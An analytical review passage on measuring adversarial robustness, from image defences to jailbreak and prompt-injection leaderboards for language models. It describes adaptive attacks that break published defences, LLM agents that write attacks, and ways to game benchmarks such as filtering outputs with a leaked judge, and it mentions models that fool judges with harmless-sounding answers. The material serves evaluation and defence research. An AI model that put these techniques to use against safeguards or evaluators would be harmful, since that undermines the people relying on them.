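Under ordinary PGD, the noise appears to improve robustness by 9 to 12 points. When the attack averages gradients, all three noisy networks are less robust than the plain one. The comparison is fair to them because averaging would not strengthen the attack on a network without randomness. In a larger experiment with a vision transformer and all 1,000 classes, the gain under ordinary PGD again became a loss under averaged gradients.

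Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist but don't claim this would make the checklist complete. The noise passed the original checklist because it only weakened PGD, which still beat FGSM and still did better with a larger budget.

### Comparable scores or tight ones

Fixed suites give comparable, repeatable scores and take little effort to run, and testers don't need to understand a model to use them. The results of adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill and effort. Suppose experts work on model A for three months and reduce its score from 60% to 52%, while model B gets one afternoon of attention and stays at 58%. B may score higher only because attackers spent less time on it.

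Defenders of adaptive attacks can reply that a fixed suite has the same problem, only less visibly, because it also overestimates robustness by different amounts for different models.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence of how much the overestimate varies. It compared AutoAttack with attacks that a program built separately for each of 24 defences. On ten of the defences, the tailored attacks found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. On the other 14, they were about as strong as AutoAttack or slightly stronger. AutoAttack was therefore adequate for more than half of the defences, but no one could have identified which ones from its scores alone.

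A suite with a fixed number of steps needs little computation, but it gives a better score to a defence that slows the attack down without making the model more robust. Athalye and colleagues object to any artificial limit on the attacker's computation, such as a cap of less than a few thousand iterations. They argue that a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes a second.

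Adaptive tests also have a weakness when developers run them on their own defences, because a developer whose attack fails has a reason to stop there. Tramèr and colleagues' 13 cases suggest that many do. An outsider has more reason to continue but also more work to do. Carlini and colleagues mention that, in the analysis of the ICLR 2018 defences, re-implementing the defences took five times as long as evaluating them.

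A fixed suite is probably better for ranking adversarially trained networks without unusual components, because it overestimates their robustness by small and similar amounts. Testing a claim that a new type of defence is robust requires an adaptive attack by someone other than the defence's developers. RobustBench allows for both with its AutoAttack and "best known" columns, although the second depends on volunteers.

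### Can the attacker be automated?

If software could adapt an attack to each new model, organisers would no longer have to wait for volunteers. Yao and colleagues' program tries to do this by searching through combinations of reusable parts, although Tramèr and colleagues' blanket statement would seem to rule it out. But such a program can use only the techniques its designers included, so it is closest to a very large and flexible attack suite.

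Language models could in principle go further, because they can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* on 75 implementations of image defences. They narrowed more than 600,000 research papers down to 211 suitable defences with public code, but couldn't get most of them to run. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The other 24 came from a self-study course and were published defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

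An agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and edit files, gets the defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images. It has to return altered versions of the images, and an attack counts as successful if it brings accuracy below half of the clean figure. The agent works through four tasks in order. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model in the first version of the study, the number of the 51 research defences that got through each task was:

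| Task | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make the model differentiable | 22 |
| Run a useful FGSM attack | 13 |
| Run a successful PGD attack | 11 |

Attacks on twenty defences failed at the first task, which is ordinary software work. The models broke none of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an outdated software library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The later failures had more to do with adaptation. When a defence obfuscated the gradients and made them useless for an attack, the agent never found the right fix. In one case it replaced the missing gradient with the sum of the pixel values, which doesn't help an attack either.

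The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has better results:

| Attacker | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

These figures date from July 2025, and language models have improved a lot since then, so 37% probably understates what agents can do now. The two columns also show that results on tidy exercises are a poor predictor of results on research defences. Opus 4 was only slightly better than 3.5 Sonnet on the course defences but broke more than twice as many research defences.

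Some of those defences have published attacks that the models may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving the agent the attack paper directly didn't noticeably improve its results. They also warn that success on the benchmark doesn't definitively show that a defence is broken, since they may have run the defence with poor settings.

Work on language-model defences supports the same conclusion. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents invented attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones, and argues that such a search should be the minimum test for a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates adaptive attacks on agents and finds that they often succeed where fixed ones fail. However, when *APEX* (2026) ran *AutoDojo* against another model, the adapted attacks hardly improved on the originals.

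Agents suit leaderboards well because the server can check their altered images without trusting the agents. An organiser could run a fixed suite on every entry, give an agent the code and the images that the suite failed to break, and publish the lower score in a separate column. In the first version of AutoAdvExBench, the language models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At the higher price, testing all 99 rows of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking would cost about $370, not counting the computation for the attacks. The server would also already have the models running, which removes much of the work that slows human attackers.

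An agent's failure to break a model would be much weaker evidence about its robustness than a success. Suppose half of the submitted models are fragile and the agent breaks 37% of the fragile ones. A model that survives has a 39% chance of being fragile, compared with 50% before the test. If the agent broke 87%, the chance would fall to about 12%. The organiser should therefore test the agent regularly on defences with known weaknesses and publish its success rate next to the scores. A newer agent would also have to attack the old entries, or the latest submissions would face a harder test than the rest.

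Developers could tune a defence against a public agent, as they can against AutoAttack, and they might not even need to change the model. On a server that used the 2025 agents, a fragile defence written for TensorFlow 1 would have survived because the agents couldn't handle the library. Brown and colleagues' plan excludes defences with obfuscated or exceptionally hard-to-reproduce code, and an automated server would need a similar rule. With such a rule, agents could already lower inflated scores as a routine step after the fixed suite, but the published results don't yet justify treating a model that survives the agents as one that has withstood an expert.

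## Shared robustness leaderboards for language models

Leaderboards for language models have most of the problems of image leaderboards and three new ones. Researchers have not agreed on a limit for the attacker, as they have with the perturbation budget for images. Someone has to judge whether an answer counts as a failure, which is harder than recognising a wrong image label. Many of the strongest models also run only on their developers' servers, so the organiser can't run a copy, as is usually possible with image models.

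Most tests concern two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden, such as explain how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material the model reads, to make it act against its user's interests. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, so lower is better.

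### Why text is harder to score

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on attacks has moved to problems less clearly defined than image robustness, which itself remains unsolved. The 2026 conference version is titled *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

The conference version explains why there is no natural budget for how much an attacker may change a language model's input. An image attack has to keep the picture nearly the same because a large change can change the right answer. A harmful answer from a language model is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so researchers let the attacker write anything. Some successful attacks are still meaningless, such as supplying a harmful text and asking the model to repeat it, which reveals no new weakness.

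Without a budget, robust accuracy is of little use for ranking language models, because current models would probably all score close to zero. A model would get credit for a harmful request only if no text of any length could get it to answer. A leaderboard therefore has to measure something else, such as how often a chosen set of attacks works or how much effort it takes to find an attack that works.

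Tests of hosted models are harder to repeat than tests of RobustBench's network files, which will give the same outputs in five years. Rando and colleagues point out that developers update many influential models without announcing it, and that a tester faces a whole system, which may include filters before and after the model. A hosted model may have changed by the time someone tries to repeat the test, so its score needs a date as well as a model name.

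Some researchers consider jailbreaks conceptually simpler than adversarial images because the model only has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, rather than give the right label in each one. This goal is easier to state, but the evaluator still has to recognise the behaviour and search an unlimited space of prompts for it.

### What organisers publish and what they withhold

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, followed RobustBench's open approach. They published their harmful requests and their judges, so anyone could test an attack or a defence. Five of RobustBench's eight authors also worked on JailbreakBench. Open tests are easy to repeat, but developers can also train on them, and later organisers kept more to themselves:

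| Benchmark | Public | Withheld | Who runs the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, JailbreakBench (2024) | Requests, attacks, judge | Nothing | Anyone |
| AILuminate v1.0 (2025) | 1,200 practice prompts | Official prompts, details of the judge | MLCommons |
| Agent Red Teaming (2025) | Method, sample attacks | The leaderboard's attacks | Gray Swan |
| AI Security Leaderboard (2026) | Method, results | Some of the attacks | FAR.AI |

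*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics. The benchmark covers 12 hazards, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice, and has a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same collection. It publishes a tenth of the practice set and provides the rest on request. It keeps the 12,000 official prompts confidential to resist overfitting, and holds more prompts in reserve that it can rotate in to check for overfitting.

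Test prompts for a hosted model are harder to keep secret than the images in the image contests, where submitted programs ran in isolation on the organiser's machines. A hosted model runs on its developer's machines, so the organiser has to send the developer every secret prompt to test it. After the first test, secrecy depends on the developer not searching its own logs. MLCommons therefore also relies on rules. For instance, developers may not work out which topics the benchmark covers and make the model refuse to discuss them. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban.

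MLCommons keeps the judge secret too. It uses several language models to decide whether an answer breaks the rules, but doesn't say which ones or how it combines their outputs. If developers had the judge, they could use it to filter their model's answers and get a perfect score even if the system still had flaws. Rando and colleagues describe the same loophole, where a defence is perfectly safe by definition because it rejects every output the benchmark's judge would call unsafe.

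The official prompts represent naive users and users who know a few simple tricks, but not experts. Ghosh and colleagues state that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get substantially more unsafe answers. In a side study by the company PRISM Eval, an automated search raised the effectiveness of prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

### 1.8 million attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor and judge. Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 language models in 44 simulated settings. The agents had tools such as access to medical records or a shop. Participants didn't know which model they were facing, and they competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make the agents break their rules.

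The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Depending on what one counts, the contest had three very different success rates:

- About 3.4% of attempts succeeded.
- By user session, which can contain several attempts, the average success rate was 12.7%. It was 5.7% for attacks through the chat and 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside data.
- Every model gave in to every one of the behaviours that participants tried to provoke in it.

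These rates do not rank the models fairly, because participants chose how much effort to spend on each agent and improved with practice. OpenAI's o3, for example, was added late, which may have raised the success rate of attacks against it.

The organisers then built a fixed test, Agent Red Teaming (ART), from the successful attacks. They filtered these with a stricter judge and took up to five for each combination of the 44 behaviours and 22 models, which gave 4,700 attacks. When they ran the test on 19 models, one attack per behaviour provoked between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, and ten per behaviour provoked nearly all of them on most models.

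These rates are much higher than the contest's 3.4% because every attack in the set had already worked on some model. The selection also favours models that weren't in the contest, because none of the attacks were developed against them. Two such models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, were still vulnerable, but this advantage could explain a small improvement from one generation to the next. The organisers could remove the advantage by scoring each contest model without the attacks found on it.

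The organisers give overfitting and misuse as reasons for keeping the leaderboard private. Misuse is rarely a concern with image benchmarks, since an altered picture of a panda harms nobody, but a prompt that makes a shopping agent break the law also works outside the benchmark. The organisers planned to add new attacks from future contests.

### One attempt or many

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three common versions of the attack success rate. The first averages over all attempts. The second counts a harmful request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds, and the third does so if any of several kinds of attack succeeds. The third corresponds to AutoAttack's per-image worst case.

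Suppose one attempt on request i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and attempts are independent. The share of m requests that an attacker is expected to break within k attempts is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-(1-p_i)^k\Big)$$

The result depends on how the chances are spread over the requests, and not only on their average. Take two invented models:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
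|---|---|---|---|
| A: each attempt has a 5% chance on every request | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| B: attacks always work on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A leaderboard that allows one attack attempt ranks model A as more robust than model B, while one that allows ten ranks B first. Both rankings are correct, but A is the worse choice if an attacker can retry freely, and B may be worse if the provider closes accounts after the first few suspicious prompts.

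Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that a model's settings can have a similar effect. They attacked a model with 100 harmful prompts while varying its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. The average success rate for one attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success chances of individual prompts became much more varied. An attacker gains more from trying again at higher temperatures, because at low temperature the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

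They say that comparing a one-attempt success rate with a best-of-many rate is like a medical trial comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample wouldn't make the comparison valid, because the two numbers measure different things. They ask researchers to state what counts as success, which requests matter and what the attacker may do before comparing rates.

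### Fixed attacks, automated search and human testers

Attack success rates exceed the originally reported figures by the most when attackers adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had tested these defences with fixed collections of known attacks or weak automated ones, and most had reported success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

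On one set of simulated agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that rely on the wording of the prompt, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against a third defence, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. The most resistant filter tested still let 71% of attacks through. Against a defence that depends on a secret, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it.

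Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human testers, who found successful attacks in every scenario. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the testers 100%. The testers' figure combines the results of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical tester beats the automated search. But a deployed model also faces many attackers at once, and a single success may be enough.

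Simple programs such as PGD find adversarial examples for image classifiers far better than people do, which is why an automated suite like AutoAttack can serve as a standard test. No program does this reliably for text yet, so a low attack success rate under an automated suite is weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

The study doesn't rank the 12 defences, and its success rates aren't comparable between them, because Nasr and colleagues chose whichever of a few general attack methods seemed most likely to work on each defence and largely followed the test in its original paper. They also set no tight limit on computation, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work that took. Their results show that near-zero success rates for fixed attacks did not indicate robustness for most of these defences, but the study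 doesn't show how other defences would fare.

### Judges that make mistakes

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so another language model usually judges them. According to Rando and colleagues, many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. An attack that fools the model may also fool the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that judges are unreliable for measuring robustness and examines how well they perform on new attacks, new models and new kinds of request. It cites earlier findings that judges give too much weight to style and that some models deceive them with answers that only sound harmful.

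Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured their judge's errors for the leaderboard of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. Members of the team labelled 600 answers by hand. The judge wrongly reported a success for 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If t is the true success rate, α the rate of false alarms and β the rate of misses, the measured rate is

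$$t\,(1-\beta)+(1-t)\,\alpha$$

If α and β are the same for every model, errors don't change the ranking in expectation. With these figures, they shrink a gap of 10 points to 7.4. But the error rates differ between models. The false-alarm rate was 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% for each of the others. Suppose model X has a true success rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, while model Y has 3% and 1%, and the judge misses 23.6% of successes on both. The measured rates are 5.3% for X and 3.3% for Y, so the leaderboard ranks them in the wrong order. Such reversals are most likely among robust models, where false alarms can outnumber real successes.

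The miss rate may be much higher in practice than 23.6%. Two thirds of the labelled answers came from the two models easiest to break, and the researchers chose these answers so that the judge had called about half of them successes. The published rates imply that the judge missed about 58 jailbreaks. If all of these were among the roughly 200 answers it had cleared for those two models, 29% of those cleared answers were jailbreaks. In a test with 100 reported successes and 900 cleared answers, the same share would mean 261 missed jailbreaks, more than twice the number reported. Applying the 23.6% rate to such a test would require correcting for how the researchers chose the sample.

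False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. With a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and independent errors, a model that never gives a harmful answer would appear broken on 21% of requests after ten attempts and on 90% after 100. An organiser who scores the best of many attempts should therefore have people check the reported successes, as Nasr and colleagues did. This takes much less work than checking the failures, but it does not find missed jailbreaks.

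AILuminate's judge, by contrast, raises many false alarms because MLCommons designed it to miss as few violations as possible. The top grade, "Excellent", allows at most 0.1% unsafe answers, or 12 out of 12,000. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, about 120 of a flawless system's answers would count as violations, and it couldn't get the grade. No system has received it, and false alarms may be part of the reason.

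The four lower grades depend on the ratio between a system's rate of unsafe answers and that of a reference system. Ghosh and colleagues argue that false alarms affect both rates, which substantially reduces their effect on the grade. The reduction is smaller than this suggests, because adding about the same amount to both rates changes their ratio. Suppose a system gives 1% unsafe answers, the reference gives 2%, and the judge flags 3% of safe answers by mistake. The true ratio is 0.5, which earns "Very Good", but the measured rates are 4.0% and 4.9%, a ratio of about 0.8, which earns only "Good". Ghosh and colleagues warn that a result's margin of error can span several grades.

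### What fixed attacks are still good for

After the results of Nasr and colleagues, one might give up on fixed attacks altogether. FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, uses them deliberately. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that search against the live model because running such a search for every model and request would have been too expensive. Instead they combined known techniques into 1,500 fixed attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester, and called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as biology or cyberattacks. The results for the four main models:

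| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is far too large for judge errors to explain. The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because the judge missed 33% of jailbreaks in biology. An attack that always worked might score only 67% there and fall short of the 75% threshold.

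The organisers also drew the random attacks from a defined population, unlike the hidden image attacks, which makes a statistical bound possible. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the share that would work is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The population contains more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% could still be 300,000 working attacks, and the bound covers only combinations of these techniques.

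Random attacks predicted where the expert's attacks would work. Across the five domains and the two weaker models, the rank correlation between the two success rates was 0.93. A low-effort random test may therefore be enough to find a model's weak areas. However, ten data points from two models are limited evidence, and the expert used the same building blocks as the random attacks.

Fixed attacks are most useful for comparing versions of one model. When FAR.AI ran the expert's attacks on Grok 4.3 and then on its successor, the number of universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten to zero, while results in the other four domains stayed about the same or got worse. If testers had adapted their attacks to each version, it would have been unclear whether these differences came from the model or the testers.

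Developers can use a fixed set in the same way for regression testing, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed against the old version and 30 against the new one. The new version might stop 28 of the old 50 but let through eight that the old version stopped. Those eight show where the update did harm, while the overall success rate shows only an improvement.

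A falling success rate on old attacks can also mean that the developer has merely blocked those prompts. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public techniques they used because they expected providers to have patched the well-known versions. AILuminate grades systems relative to a reference system, so a system's grade can change even when the system hasn't. If a system gives 2% unsafe answers and the reference system improves from 2% to 0.6%, the first system's grade drops from "Good" to "Poor". The percentage of unsafe answers is therefore better than the grade for tracking a system over time.

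MLCommons has a separate test that applies publicly known jailbreaks and reports how much worse a system does than under ordinary prompts. All 39 models it tested did worse under attack. The results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, doesn't name the systems, so buyers can't use it to choose between them.

A fixed set also covers only one form of attack. Cisco (2026), which sells security software for AI systems, compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation. Which type succeeded more often depended on the model, with gaps of up to 35 points in one direction and 55 in the other. HarmBench and AILuminate use single messages, so their results can't replace a test with longer conversations.

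Developers also publish their own attack success rates, for example in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, they usually describe safeguards in their own terms and compare a model with its predecessor, which shows improvement but not how it compares with rivals. Nasr and colleagues cite 2025 publications by Meta's Llama team and xAI as examples of testing with fixed collections of known attacks. To compare two such figures, a reader needs to know whether the attacker could adapt, how many attempts were allowed per request, who ran the test and which filters were active. For example, a 1% success rate per attempt becomes 63% after 100 independent attempts if every request is equally vulnerable.
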